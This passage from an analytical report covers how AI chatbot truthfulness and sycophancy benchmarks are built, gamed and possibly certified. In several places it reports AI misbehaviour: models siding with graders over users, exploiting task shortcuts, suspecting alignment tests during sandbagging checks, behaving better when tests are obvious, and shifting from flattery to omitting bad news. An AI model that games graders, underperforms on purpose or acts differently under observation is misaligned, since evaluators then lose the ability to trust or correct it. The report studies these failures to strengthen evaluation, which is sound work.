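The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. The chatbots also credited sources unevenly, and in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

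Someone who reads last year's figure for a benefit, or the English rule when she lives in Scotland, may lose money she is entitled to. An ordinary accuracy benchmark could easily miss both errors, because its reference answers rarely change and may not distinguish between the UK's nations.

Repeating a test daily is good at catching unstable answers. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a single test will miss the fault 90% of the time. With daily tests over 70 days, the chance of missing it is below 0.1%, assuming errors on different days are independent.

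Repetition does much less for an overall score. The 95% margin of error on average accuracy is roughly

1.96 × √(B/Q + W/(Q × R))

where Q is the number of questions, R is the number of times the tester asks each one, B is the variance in accuracy between questions, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to one question. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time overall, but some questions are much harder for it than others, so that B = 0.09 and W = 0.07. Then:

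| Questions | Times asked | Answers to mark | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 22 | ±17 points |
| 22 | 70 | 1,540 | ±13 points |
| 88 | 1 | 88 | ±8 points |

The figures are invented, and the formula assumes the questions are a random sample, but Full Fact's are not. Still, 22 questions are probably too few to rank five chatbots on general reliability, even if Full Fact repeats them many times. They are much better suited to showing particular kinds of failure. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and could add questions in those.

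### Where Full Fact rules on answers

Full Fact publishes a benchmark answer for each question and applies the same editorial standards to chatbots as to politicians and the media. It is therefore judging the answers, although some of its criteria require more judgment than others.

Testing consistency doesn't require deciding which answer is right. Timeliness and factuality need a reference answer, but for many of these questions it comes from a law or an official figure that few people would dispute. Transparency is harder to test because someone has to decide which sources are high quality. Civic responsibility depends most on judgement, since annotators have to decide what counts as balance and which claims are misinformation.

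Voter ID raises several kinds of questions at once. The law determines which documents a voter must show at a polling station. Whether the requirement keeps many eligible people from voting is an empirical question, on which the evidence may be incomplete. Whether it is worth having is a question of values. A benchmark answer that covered only the law would be nearly neutral, but it would be a poor test of how a chatbot handles the debate.

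Consistency scoring also has to allow for correct answers that change over time. If a benefit rate changes on 1 April, a chatbot that still gives the old figure on 2 April is consistent but wrong. A tester who scored consistency without dated reference answers would penalise a chatbot that updated its figure. Full Fact's criterion is "materially the same answer", so its annotators presumably allow for such changes, but a maintainer who automated the scoring would have to add dates to the reference answers.

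This doesn't make Full Fact's work unsuitable for the proposal, because maintaining a benchmark and certifying a method are separate jobs. A certifier could examine how Full Fact writes its reference answers and handles corrections without endorsing each answer. Anyone who thinks an answer on asylum support is slanted can read it and say so. The two jobs would be harder to tell apart if people took a certificate for the method as support for Full Fact's larger aim of assessing which AI tools the public can trust.

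### Other shared tests

Several organisations can apply one test together, so that no single newsroom or country has to supply all the judges. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists assessed answers in 14 languages and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language.

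Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots with the help of experts, has worked on a larger scale. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports on 3,136 prompts and 12,542 expert-judged responses from four chatbots. The subjects included politics, foreign affairs, health care and everyday consumer questions.

Its main finding is that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections had at least one serious flaw. Forum AI counts factual errors, obvious slant towards one party, and citations of media controlled by a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% had at least one factual error, so at least 54% of the election answers failed only on slant or sources. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that chatbots are nearly always wrong about elections. As with Grok's 20.4% bias rate, the total is hard to use without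 a breakdown.

The rule about sources also needs care. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of the answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. ChatGPT did so 51% of the time and Grok 44%. A tester can count such citations without judging whether the answer is correct. But an answer about what the Chinese government says it wants might reasonably cite Global Times if it identifies the source. A better rule would distinguish citing an outlet for a government's position from citing it as a reliable source of facts.

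*epistemic-bench*, the small prototype with demonstration scores, is more useful for its design than for its results. Its test of precise wording gives a claim 1 point if it is true, half a point if it is true but ambiguous, 0 if nobody can establish whether it is true, and −1 if a reader could take it as false. An answer with five true claims and one false one scores (5 − 1)/6 = 67%, although 83% of its claims are true. The penalty makes it harder to hide a false claim among safe ones, but an answer with 19 true claims and one false one would still score 90%.

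The prototype's sample sizes are too small to distinguish models with similar scores. Its calibration test has 30 questions, so if a model answers 80% correctly, its accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 points. The designers display these error ranges and warn that they can't reliably rank models whose ranges overlap.

### Whether the score measures the trait

More questions would narrow the margin of error but would not help if they measured the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The team filtered 46,114 papers from leading conferences by keyword and then with a language model, and 29 experts read the remaining papers.

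They found weaknesses in almost every paper:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
- 61.2% measured something made up of several abilities, which the reviewers think testers should measure separately where they can;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

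The review mostly relied on one reader per paper, and when two people read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024. The exact percentages matter less than the general pattern. Researchers often compare models on a loosely defined trait without checking whether the differences are due to chance.

A sensible-looking test can mislead. The review gives the example of the AIME mathematics contest, which bans calculators and so uses convenient numbers. A model that does well on its problems may still struggle with larger numbers. Similarly, a sycophancy test made up entirely of cheerful business plans may not predict how a model responds to a frightened parent who hopes to hear that a child's symptoms are nothing serious.

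Psychologists have two standard checks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both to language models. Convergent validity means different tests of the same trait give related results. Discriminant validity means those results can be distinguished from the results of tests for other traits. Both checks are practical on a large scale, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to examine 56 benchmarks.

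In the simplest version of the underlying model, each test score is a mixture of one shared trait and noise:

xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a model's score on test i, θ is how much of the trait the model has, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on the trait, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the trait are standardized and the eᵢ are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. For example, two sycophancy tests that each have λ = 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.64.

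Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between their two kinds of objection, stated opinions and mere disputes. They tested only ten models, so the estimate is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that both kinds are good measures of a single trait called sycophancy. A shared benchmark should probably report a separate score for each kind, even though a single score would be easier for newspapers to report.

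TruthfulQA fails the other check as a measure of honesty because its scores also rise with knowledge. A maintainer can look for this problem by comparing models' scores on a new honesty test with their scores on tests of general knowledge. If the two rank models in almost the same order, the honesty test may give buyers little new information.

### Training on the questions

A test can become less valid as developers respond to it. Forethought's plan to have developers train towards the benchmark carries this risk. The risk is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being informative once people optimise for it.

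Baack and colleagues distinguish between using knowledge of how a test works and the more serious problem of training on its contents, called contamination. Bean and colleagues expect some contamination even when developers act in good faith, because public questions can end up in the huge collections of text that models learn from. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones.

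Scores can also become inflated more slowly, without anyone training on the test questions. Suppose a company tries 50 training recipes and keeps whichever produces the model that scores best on a public honesty test. The company has selected a model that happens to suit those questions. After several rounds, the scores may rise much more than the models' honesty.

Developers can game flip tests too, even though the tests have no answer key. Anthropic's pairs of political prompts are public, so a developer could train a model to treat the two prompts in each pair alike without changing its slant on other topics.

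A maintainer can look for contamination by writing one pool of questions, dividing it at random into a public set and a private one, and comparing a model's scores on the two. Without random division, the private questions might be harder. Suppose a model scores 96% on the public set and 88% on the private set. With 1,000 public questions and 500 private ones, roughly the size of MASK, the gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 30 questions in each set, the gap would be only 1.2 times its standard error, so the maintainer of a small benchmark may be unable to tell whether developers have trained on it.

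### Tuning to the grader

A model can also learn what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

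The experiment concerns graders used in training, while a benchmark normally grades a model only after training. But a developer who wants a better score on a public benchmark has a reason to train with the same grading model and instructions. If that grader scores polite non-answers as fair treatment, the model may learn to give them.

Maintainers usually defend an automatic grader by showing that it agrees with people. *epistemic-bench* won't publish its precision scores unless the grader reaches 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

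κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement makes a considerable difference. Suppose a person and a grading model each pass 85% of answers and agree on 90%. They would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61, which only just clears the threshold.

Agreement can also fall after maintainers measure it. They calculate kappa on one set of answers, but a later model may have learned to produce answers that the grader rates highly and a careful person would not. Maintainers would have to repeat the measurement on a sample of answers from each new model. They could also switch between graders without announcing which comes next, but they would then need to show that the graders are about equally strict.

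### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer can raise a model's reported score without changing the model by running the test several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 independent test items. Its score will vary by about 4 points (one standard deviation) from run to run, and the expected score for the best of ten runs is about 86%. Companies with equally good models that each reported a single run would average 80%.

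The same thing can happen across tests. Baack and colleagues describe the benchmarks that developers report in announcements as a curated subset of those they run internally. A company that tries a dozen measures of bias and publishes the most flattering one may mislead its readers without saying anything false.

A maintainer can prevent the first problem by setting the number of runs in advance and reporting the average and the spread, and can deal with the second by not letting developers choose the tests. Even then, a developer who can run the test privately may try many versions of a model and release the one that scored highest by chance. That model should score lower when the maintainer runs it on fresh questions, which is one reason not to rely on the developer's figure.

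### Recognising a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual, even if it has never seen the questions or the grader. Finke and Casper couldn't rule this out as the reason the newest models showed the least partiality towards their makers.

An instruction to defend a plainly false story about poverty statistics looks a lot like an honesty test. Full Fact's questions are probably harder to recognize as tests, because a question about voter ID looks like something an ordinary voter might type.

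A tester can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by writing each item in two versions, one that resembles an exam question and one that resembles an ordinary request. Suppose a model gives in to baseless objections 5% of the time in the first version and 20% in the second. The 15-point difference suggests that the model behaves better when a test is obvious, although the tester would have to rule out other effects of the wording. The difference may also understate the problem, because the model could have recognised some of the disguised items as tests.

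Even if the questions are kept secret, they can still look like a test. Using people's own accounts, as the Princeton election study did, comes closer to ordinary use and makes it harder for the company to recognise the tester. Someone who sends the same 22 questions every morning from one account would be easy to pick out in the company's logs. But personal accounts contain different memories and settings, so the tester gives up some control.

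### Published or secret questions

Publishing a benchmark's questions and answers lets outsiders find mistakes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of difficult academic questions. According to Baack and colleagues, it found that 29% of them (give or take 3.7 points) had reference answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. Similar errors in a secret truth-seeking benchmark would penalise models that got the facts right, and outsiders would be unable to show it.

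However, openness does not guarantee that anyone acts on the mistakes. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in the 2025 announcements came after the FutureHouse review.

Developers could use Full Fact's published answers to fix their chatbots' responses to the 22 questions, which would help people who ask them. But a higher score in the next report would then say little about how well the chatbots answer the thousands of other questions on which the rules differ between England and Scotland. Publication doesn't guarantee that even the 22 responses will improve. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models gave misinformation about false claims and fake content both before and after Full Fact had written about them.

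Maintainers have four main ways to balance the two.

| Approach | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden items | The method and some sample questions | Errors in the scored questions can go unnoticed |
| Rotating items | Each set after its retirement | The new set may be easier or harder |
| Delayed release | Everything, but later | People may already have relied on a faulty score |
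| Changing methods | Each published version | Scores from different versions may not be comparable |

MASK already has a hidden set of questions, and *epistemic-bench* plans to take its official scores from a private set. But to test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the maintainer has to send the questions there. The developer could keep them unless a contract forbids it, so a hidden set may be reliable at first but become less so with repeated testing.

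Rotation deals with this by replacing questions after use, but it makes changes in scores over time harder to interpret. The usual remedy is to run an old model on the new questions. If it scored 80% on last year's set and scores 74% on this year's, the new set is about 6 points harder for it. A new model's 82% this year would correspond to roughly 88% on last year's set. This works only if the developer still offers the old model unchanged and the new questions are harder for both models by about the same amount.

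The maintainer can combine rotation with delayed release by publishing each question set, its answers and the grader's decisions after scoring is over. To show that nobody altered the questions in the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file beforehand, a short code that would almost certainly no longer match if anyone changed a word. Critics would still have to wait for the release, so the maintainer would need a way to correct old scores when critics found errors.

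**Changing methods.** Forethought suggests varying the evaluation methods, which makes it harder to tune a model to one grader or one style of question but also makes scores harder to compare over time. Euro NCAP, which has rated the crash safety of new cars since 1997, documents its changes and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. A truth-seeking benchmark could do the same, and run both the old and new methods for one round to show how much the change affects scores.

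The best arrangement is probably to publish the method from the start, keep the scored questions private while they are in use, and release them afterwards. Outsiders could criticise the prompts, scoring rule and number of runs immediately, and the individual questions a few months later.

Replacing questions would take much more work for some traits than for others. For a flip test, a maintainer can write new business plans or swap in new company names without establishing any correct answers. For calibration or precise wording, each replacement question needs a new reference answer, which someone has to check. Full Fact's questions take even more work because the correct answer can change while the test is running.

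## What it means to certify an evaluation method

Suppose a maintainer runs the flip test for sycophancy with private business plans, a published scoring rule and a fixed number of runs. The result is the 24-point gap from the earlier example, with 78% approval for the user's plans and 54% for a rival's. If an outside body certifies this test, it confirms that the gap is a dependable measurement within stated limits. It does not certify the model, which probably shouldn't be certified with a gap that large.

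Food safety makes the same distinction. The AOAC Research Institute, an American body, certifies kits for detecting salmonella. The certificate applies to the kit and not to the food being tested, so a certified kit has worked properly when it finds salmonella in a batch of chicken.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Standards bodies already have terms for these jobs. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements.

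| Term | Meaning | In the sycophancy example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whatever has to meet the requirements | The test method, or the model |
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by following a procedure | Running the plans through the model and finding the gap |
| Declaration | A statement of conformity by the object's supplier | The maintainer announces that its own test meets the requirements |
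| Certification | A statement of conformity by a third party | An outside body confirms that the test meets them |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that a body is competent and impartial | Another organisation confirms that the certifier can do this work |
| Surveillance | Repeated checks that keep a statement valid | The certifier re-examines the test every year |

Models and methods can both be certified, but the requirements differ. A model might need to have a gap of less than 5 points, while a method might need to produce gaps within 5 points of each other when two teams use it on the same model.

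Before anyone can certify a method, somebody has to write requirements precise enough that an applicant could fail them. "Use a reliable grader" is good advice, but a certifier can't enforce it without a number for how reliable the grader must be.

A certificate also needs a scope. This one might cover single requests for feedback on business plans, in English, with web search off. A tester who used the same procedure for medical questions in Hindi couldn't cite the certificate.

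### Before release and after it

Evans and colleagues proposed certifying the AI system itself rather than the method used to evaluate it. Before deployment, certifiers would test whether a system is robustly truthful. After deployment, adjudicators would decide whether a statement someone has reported, or the system as a whole, broke the standard.

Certifying a system takes many test inputs. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, a test with 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of finding none. About 3,000 inputs give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and estimating the rate to within 30% takes more than 40,000. People can't mark that many answers by hand, so certifiers would have to automate at least part of the marking. They might also have to simulate the users, and a system could be truthful with simulated users but not with real ones.

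An average can hide a few very bad lies, so Evans and colleagues also want certifiers to search for the worst cases. They doubt that any system could avoid negligent falsehoods on every input. A more realistic requirement might be that a system never lies to cover up an earlier mistake. A program could test this by asking follow-up questions whenever the system got something wrong, and checking whether it changed its answer when shown contrary evidence.

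The certifier then has to know that the company released the same system it submitted. Computer scientists have no general way to verify this unless the user trusts some part of the remote hardware or software. Evans and colleagues suggest occasional audits, with severe penalties that include losing the certificate. Users could check which company runs a system and whether that company has ever lost a certificate.

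Adjudicators avoid unrealistic inputs because they work from real conversations. They need a record of what the system said, an agreed reading of it, and evidence about whether it was true. Software could keep costs down by screening most complaints and leaving a few for expert panels or juries. But adjudicators only see what somebody noticed and reported, and people seldom complain about flattery, so Evans and colleagues also suggest searching a new system's first few hundred conversations, with the users' consent.

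Adjudicators also have to understand the subject at least as well as the system does. In 2021 Evans and his co-authors could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but that assumption is no longer safe. A flip test largely avoids this problem because it needs no answer key.

Certifying a method also avoids some of the other difficulties. The certificate covers a written procedure, which no company can quietly swap for another version at launch, though that problem returns when a developer uses the procedure to report a score. Adjudication would still be useful to the certifier. If adjudicators kept upholding complaints about flattery by models that had done well on the certified test, the certifier would have good reason to reopen the certificate.

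### Definition, questions and repeat runs

A certifier would start with what the test claims to measure, which here is the rise in a model's approval rate when the tester attributes a plan to the user instead of to a rival. This is much narrower than sycophancy in general, and the difference matters because Huang and Zhang found that models' rankings under one kind of pressure barely predicted their rankings under another.

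The most recent guidance on this is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. It recommends that evaluators give a precise operational definition, list what that definition excludes, and measure any sub-components separately. A certificate that followed this advice would print the whole definition of "sycophancy" next to the word.

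The plans should range from plainly good to plainly bad, with many in between, because models tend to shift most on close cases. Some should be bad enough to catch a model that approves everything. The certifier would also check that changing the author doesn't change the right answer. For example, a model could reasonably give a rival's restaurant plan better odds if the rival has run three restaurants and the user is a first-time founder.

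The network warns against tuning a test on the questions used for the final score. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. A maintainer with 200 plans would then have 40 to 60 left to score, too few for a flip test (see the error bars below). The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says absolute numbers matter more, so a certifier should probably set a minimum number of scored plans.

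To check repeatability, a second team could run the test using only the written instructions. Its results won't match the first team's exactly. Even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove random choice from a model's output, answers can vary because of how the provider batches requests. The same model may also have materially different abilities when served by different providers. The network therefore wants evaluators to record the provider along with the model version and settings.

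An evaluation method should also run each question more than once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes running each task five times. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because two models with the same average can fail in very different ways. A model that flatters the user about the same ten plans in every run is easier to fix than one that flatters the user about a different ten each time, because the developer has specific cases to investigate.

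### Agreement between raters

Somebody has to decide whether each reply expresses approval of the plan. "It's a bold idea, though the cash flow worries me" could be read as approval or disapproval. The certifier would therefore have two people judge the same replies separately.

Suppose they read 100 replies, each of them counts 90 as approvals, and they agree on 90.

| | Rater B: approves | Rater B: doesn't approve | Total |
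|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: approves** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater A: doesn't approve** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high. But two raters who each handed out 90 approvals at random would agree on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of replies on average. Cohen's kappa is therefore

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

The table shows where the trouble is. Of the ten replies that rater A reads as not approving, rater B agrees about only five.

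Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If each rater had counted 50 replies as approvals and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. A certifier should therefore ask for a sample with plenty of both approvals and non-approvals, and for the full table as well as kappa.

The size of the sample matters too. The standard error of kappa is roughly

√(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ),

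where pₒ is the observed agreement, pₑ the chance agreement and n the number of replies. Here it is 0.03/0.18 ≈ 0.17, so the 95% range runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. With 100 replies, the certifier can't tell whether these raters meet the threshold of 0.60 that *epistemic-bench* uses. Narrowing the range to 0.1 either way would take about 1,100 replies.

A certifier can check an AI grader the same way as another rater. People and the grader label the same sample of replies, and the certifier calculates kappa between their labels. If the human raters only reach 0.44 with each other, a similar figure for the grader doesn't show that the grader is at fault. The maintainer would first have to define "approves" more clearly. The network wants evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests considering several graders. It doesn't set a minimum sample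 size or level of agreement.

In a flip test, a grader's overall agreement rate can hide errors that skew the result. Suppose a model approves 70% of plans regardless of who wrote them, but the grader mistakes a fifth of the rejections for approvals when the plan is the user's, perhaps because the model words those rejections more gently. The grader then reports approval rates of 76% for the user's plans and 70% for the rival's. The 6-point gap looks like sycophancy but comes entirely from the grader's errors.

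The certifier could check for this by calculating agreement separately for the two versions. The maintainer could also hide the authorship line from the grader, although a reply that mentions "your plan" would still reveal who wrote it.

### A deliberately sycophantic model

A more direct check is to run the test on a model built to flatter. Medical laboratories routinely do the equivalent by testing samples with a known result, but neither the network nor OpenAI, in its guidance for outside evaluators, asks for such a check.

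A certifier could take an ordinary model and add a program that turns some of its rejections into approvals, but only for the user's plans. Because the certifier chooses how many rejections to change, it knows the true gap between the approval rates for the user's plans and for other plans. It could create gaps of 0, 10 and 30 percentage points and check whether the test measures them correctly. It should also try a model that approves everything, and one that gives honest verdicts in gushing language. The test isn't designed to detect gushing, so the certificate should list it as outside the test's scope.

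This check quickly shows when a test is too small. Suppose each of 50 plans has a 10% chance of changing from rejection to approval when the user is the author, and nothing else varies. To rule out chance at the usual 5% level, the tester needs at least six changes, all in the user's favour (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%, whereas five give 6%). Six or more will occur only about 38% of the time. With 500 plans, the test would almost never miss the gap.

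Error bars on the original result depend on the number of plans in the same way. If the model approved all the rival's plans that it approved as the user's, except for the 24% that make up the gap, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / n).

The gap is 24 points, give or take 12 with 50 plans and give or take 4 with 500. A certifier could require a margin of error of no more than 5 points, which takes about 280 plans.

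This formula treats the plans as a random sample of the plans people might submit. More complex statistics can help when questions differ a lot in difficulty. For example, generalised linear mixed models can separate differences between questions from differences between AI models. In its publication AI 800-3, NIST applied this method to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

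A test that passes all these checks could still miss some kinds of flattery, because a certifier can only plant the kinds it has thought of.

### Reports and expiry dates

A score from a certified method can still mislead if the tester doesn't report how it was produced. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the result, and the checks for anything that could distort it. Possible distortions include refusals, leaked questions, broken questions, shortcuts that earn credit without the intended behaviour, and deliberate underperformance by the model.

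Such checks can change a result substantially. METR, an independent evaluator, initially estimated from GPT-5.4's successes that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of those successes by exploiting shortcuts, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The result of a sycophancy test might similarly depend on how the tester treats replies that decline to judge the plan. A report should give the gap both with these replies counted as rejections and with them left out.

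Reports should also include any signs that the model recognised the test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if a high score might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a figure of 0% wouldn't prove that the model hadn't recognised the test.

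A certificate should expire because the conditions it depends on change. Questions leak, a company retires the grading model, or the leading models all start scoring so close to zero that the test no longer separates them. The network recommends numbering versions so that readers can tell a bug fix from an added set of questions or a change of design. A certifier could use the same numbering to decide how much to re-examine. A bug fix might need only a note, and new questions might need a partial check, while a new grader or a change of design would need a new certificate. A fixed expiry date, perhaps a year away, would catch changes that nobody reported.

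### The criteria that already exist

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn good practice into a scored checklist. Its 46 criteria came from earlier literature and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and researchers. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 for ignoring it. At least two authors reviewed each of 24 benchmarks and agreed on the scores. Most of the benchmarks didn't report whether differences in their results were statistically significant or make those results easy for others to replicate.

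The checklist was meant to improve benchmarks, and its scoring would be too lenient for a certificate. The researchers regard an average of 10 as reasonably good. A benchmark that scored 0 on four of the 14 design criteria and 15 on the rest would average 10.7, even if the four included defining the trait and validating the automatic grader. A certifier would have to make such criteria compulsory.

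NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft groups voluntary practices under choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The network built on that draft and, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), completed its own document in time for a July meeting in Seoul.

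| Guidance | Most useful to a certifier | Main gap for a sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Criteria that a reviewer can score | A good average can hide a missing essential |
| NIST, January 2026 (draft) | A sequence from objectives to qualified claims | Mainly about what models can do |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Matching the set-up to the claim, and checks for distortion | Leaves open how to test what models tend to do |
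| The network, July 2026 | Definitions, grader checks, separate tuning data, logs and versions | Excludes tests of what models tend to do |

The last three rows have similar gaps. Most of this guidance concerns capability (what a model can do), whereas a sycophancy test measures propensity (what a model tends to do). The network's scope excludes propensity evaluations, designing new tests and interpreting results. OpenAI says in a footnote that it isn't trying to settle how third parties should evaluate such claims. The Princeton University researchers point out that NIST's draft focuses on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

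Good practice for testing capability can be bad practice for testing propensity. To find out what a model can do, a tester adjusts the prompts and tools until it performs as well as possible. OpenAI calls an avoidable failure to reach that performance "a measurement failure". But in a sycophancy test, adjusting the prompts until a model gives its most careful judgement of a business plan would remove the flattery that the test is supposed to find. Such a test should normally use the conditions an ordinary user meets, including the company's own system prompt. The network does give similar advice for tests of typical performance.

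The Princeton researchers also found that some of the reference answers in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, were wrong, which made models that solved those tasks confidently look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks that had been checked, almost all of the scores for how well models predicted their own success improved. A certifier may therefore need to be stricter about answer keys for calibration tests than for accuracy tests.

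None of the four gives the pass marks a certifier would need for the sycophancy test, such as a minimum kappa or the smallest planted gap the test must detect. Choosing those numbers would be much of the work of setting up a scheme.

### Whether anyone certifies these methods

No scheme appears to certify methods for testing truth-seeking as of December 2026.

The closest thing to a certification scheme for evaluation methods is still a plan. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia intends to turn international standards and other frameworks into practical assessment criteria, so that third parties can check whether models, infrastructure and applications conform. Criteria for test methods could presumably fit into that structure, but OpenAI doesn't mention truth-seeking.

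NIST has begun testing models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes AITE, a voluntary programme that runs submitted models on data they haven't seen. AITE started with only a few models and tasks, and NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results. The programme scores models but doesn't certify other people's evaluation methods.

More guidance is on its way, though not on this subject. The AISI announcement says that the network's next documents will pay particular attention to AI agents. In November 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment until 22 February. (Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.)

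### Whether it is too early

Some would say the science is too young for certificates. When NIST circulated an outline for a possible standard on AI testing in 2025, it asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization". Bean and colleagues' review supports this worry to some extent, since barely half of the benchmark papers they read offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to.

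The objection applies to some criteria much more than others. Statisticians have used kappa since 1960, and researchers don't need a theory of sycophancy to check whether a test can detect a planted 10-point gap. But they can't yet show with much confidence that a gap on business plans predicts flattery elsewhere. A certificate for "measuring sycophancy" would therefore be premature. One for measuring the approval gap on a described set of plans seems possible now, although it would interest fewer people.

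Starting with the criteria that are easiest to check is somewhat risky. A test can be repeatable and have excellent agreement between raters but still measure something unimportant. If certifiers checked only repeatability and agreement, maintainers might prefer simple tests with clear-cut verdicts and drop the cases that are hardest to judge, where flattery probably does the most harm.

### Whether certificates freeze methods

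Once a test is certified, its maintainer has a reason not to improve it, because every improvement may require another examination. Buyers may also prefer a certified old test to a better new one. Grok's developer has used three versions of MASK in under a year, so even a twelve-month certificate could outlast the method's usefulness.

Certifiers can reduce this by specifying what a test must achieve and leaving the procedure open. For example, a requirement to detect a planted 10-point gap at least 95% of the time lets a maintainer use human graders, an AI grader or something not yet invented, while a requirement to use 500 business plans and two human raters does not allow that choice.

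Examinations would still cost money, and a university group with a better idea may not be able to afford one. A cheaper provisional certificate, with a narrow scope and an early expiry date, might help, but only if buyers noticed that it was provisional.

### Displaced harm

Collman's objection to truthfulness standards is more troubling, because it applies even if the certified test works perfectly. He calls the problem displaced harm. If a system has something to gain by misleading people, and a standard rules out 95% of the ways it could do so, it may use the other 5% more often. He compares this to training a very strong chess program never to checkmate with its queen, when most opponents would still lose just as often in other ways.

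The label "truthful" could make this worse if it creates the misplaced trust he fears, because people would then be least wary of the kinds of manipulation the system had started to use more.

The two effects can combine to make a real improvement harmful. Suppose a model misleads users in 100 of every 10,000 conversations, 60 times by overpraising their work and 40 times by leaving out bad news. Users believe it 30% of the time, so it deceives 30 people. Its developer then trains it against a certified flip test. Overpraise falls to 5 conversations, but omissions rise to 80. The test shows a drop of more than 90%, and the total number of misleading conversations falls from 100 to 85. If the good result leads users to believe the model 40% of the time, it now deceives 34 people.

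These figures are invented, and Collman offers the outcome only as a possibility. It also depends on the model having an incentive to mislead. A model trained to keep people coming back has an incentive to start hiding bad news when the overpraise stops, while one that overpraises plans only because its training data was full of polite feedback has no particular incentive to do so. So the risk seems greatest for the companies whose claims most need checking.

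Collman thinks standards that make their limits clear may help, because people could then keep distrusting what the standards don't cover. He also considers whether people might learn from a system that is scrupulous in some ways and noticeably manipulative in others, but he doubts that most would draw the right lesson.

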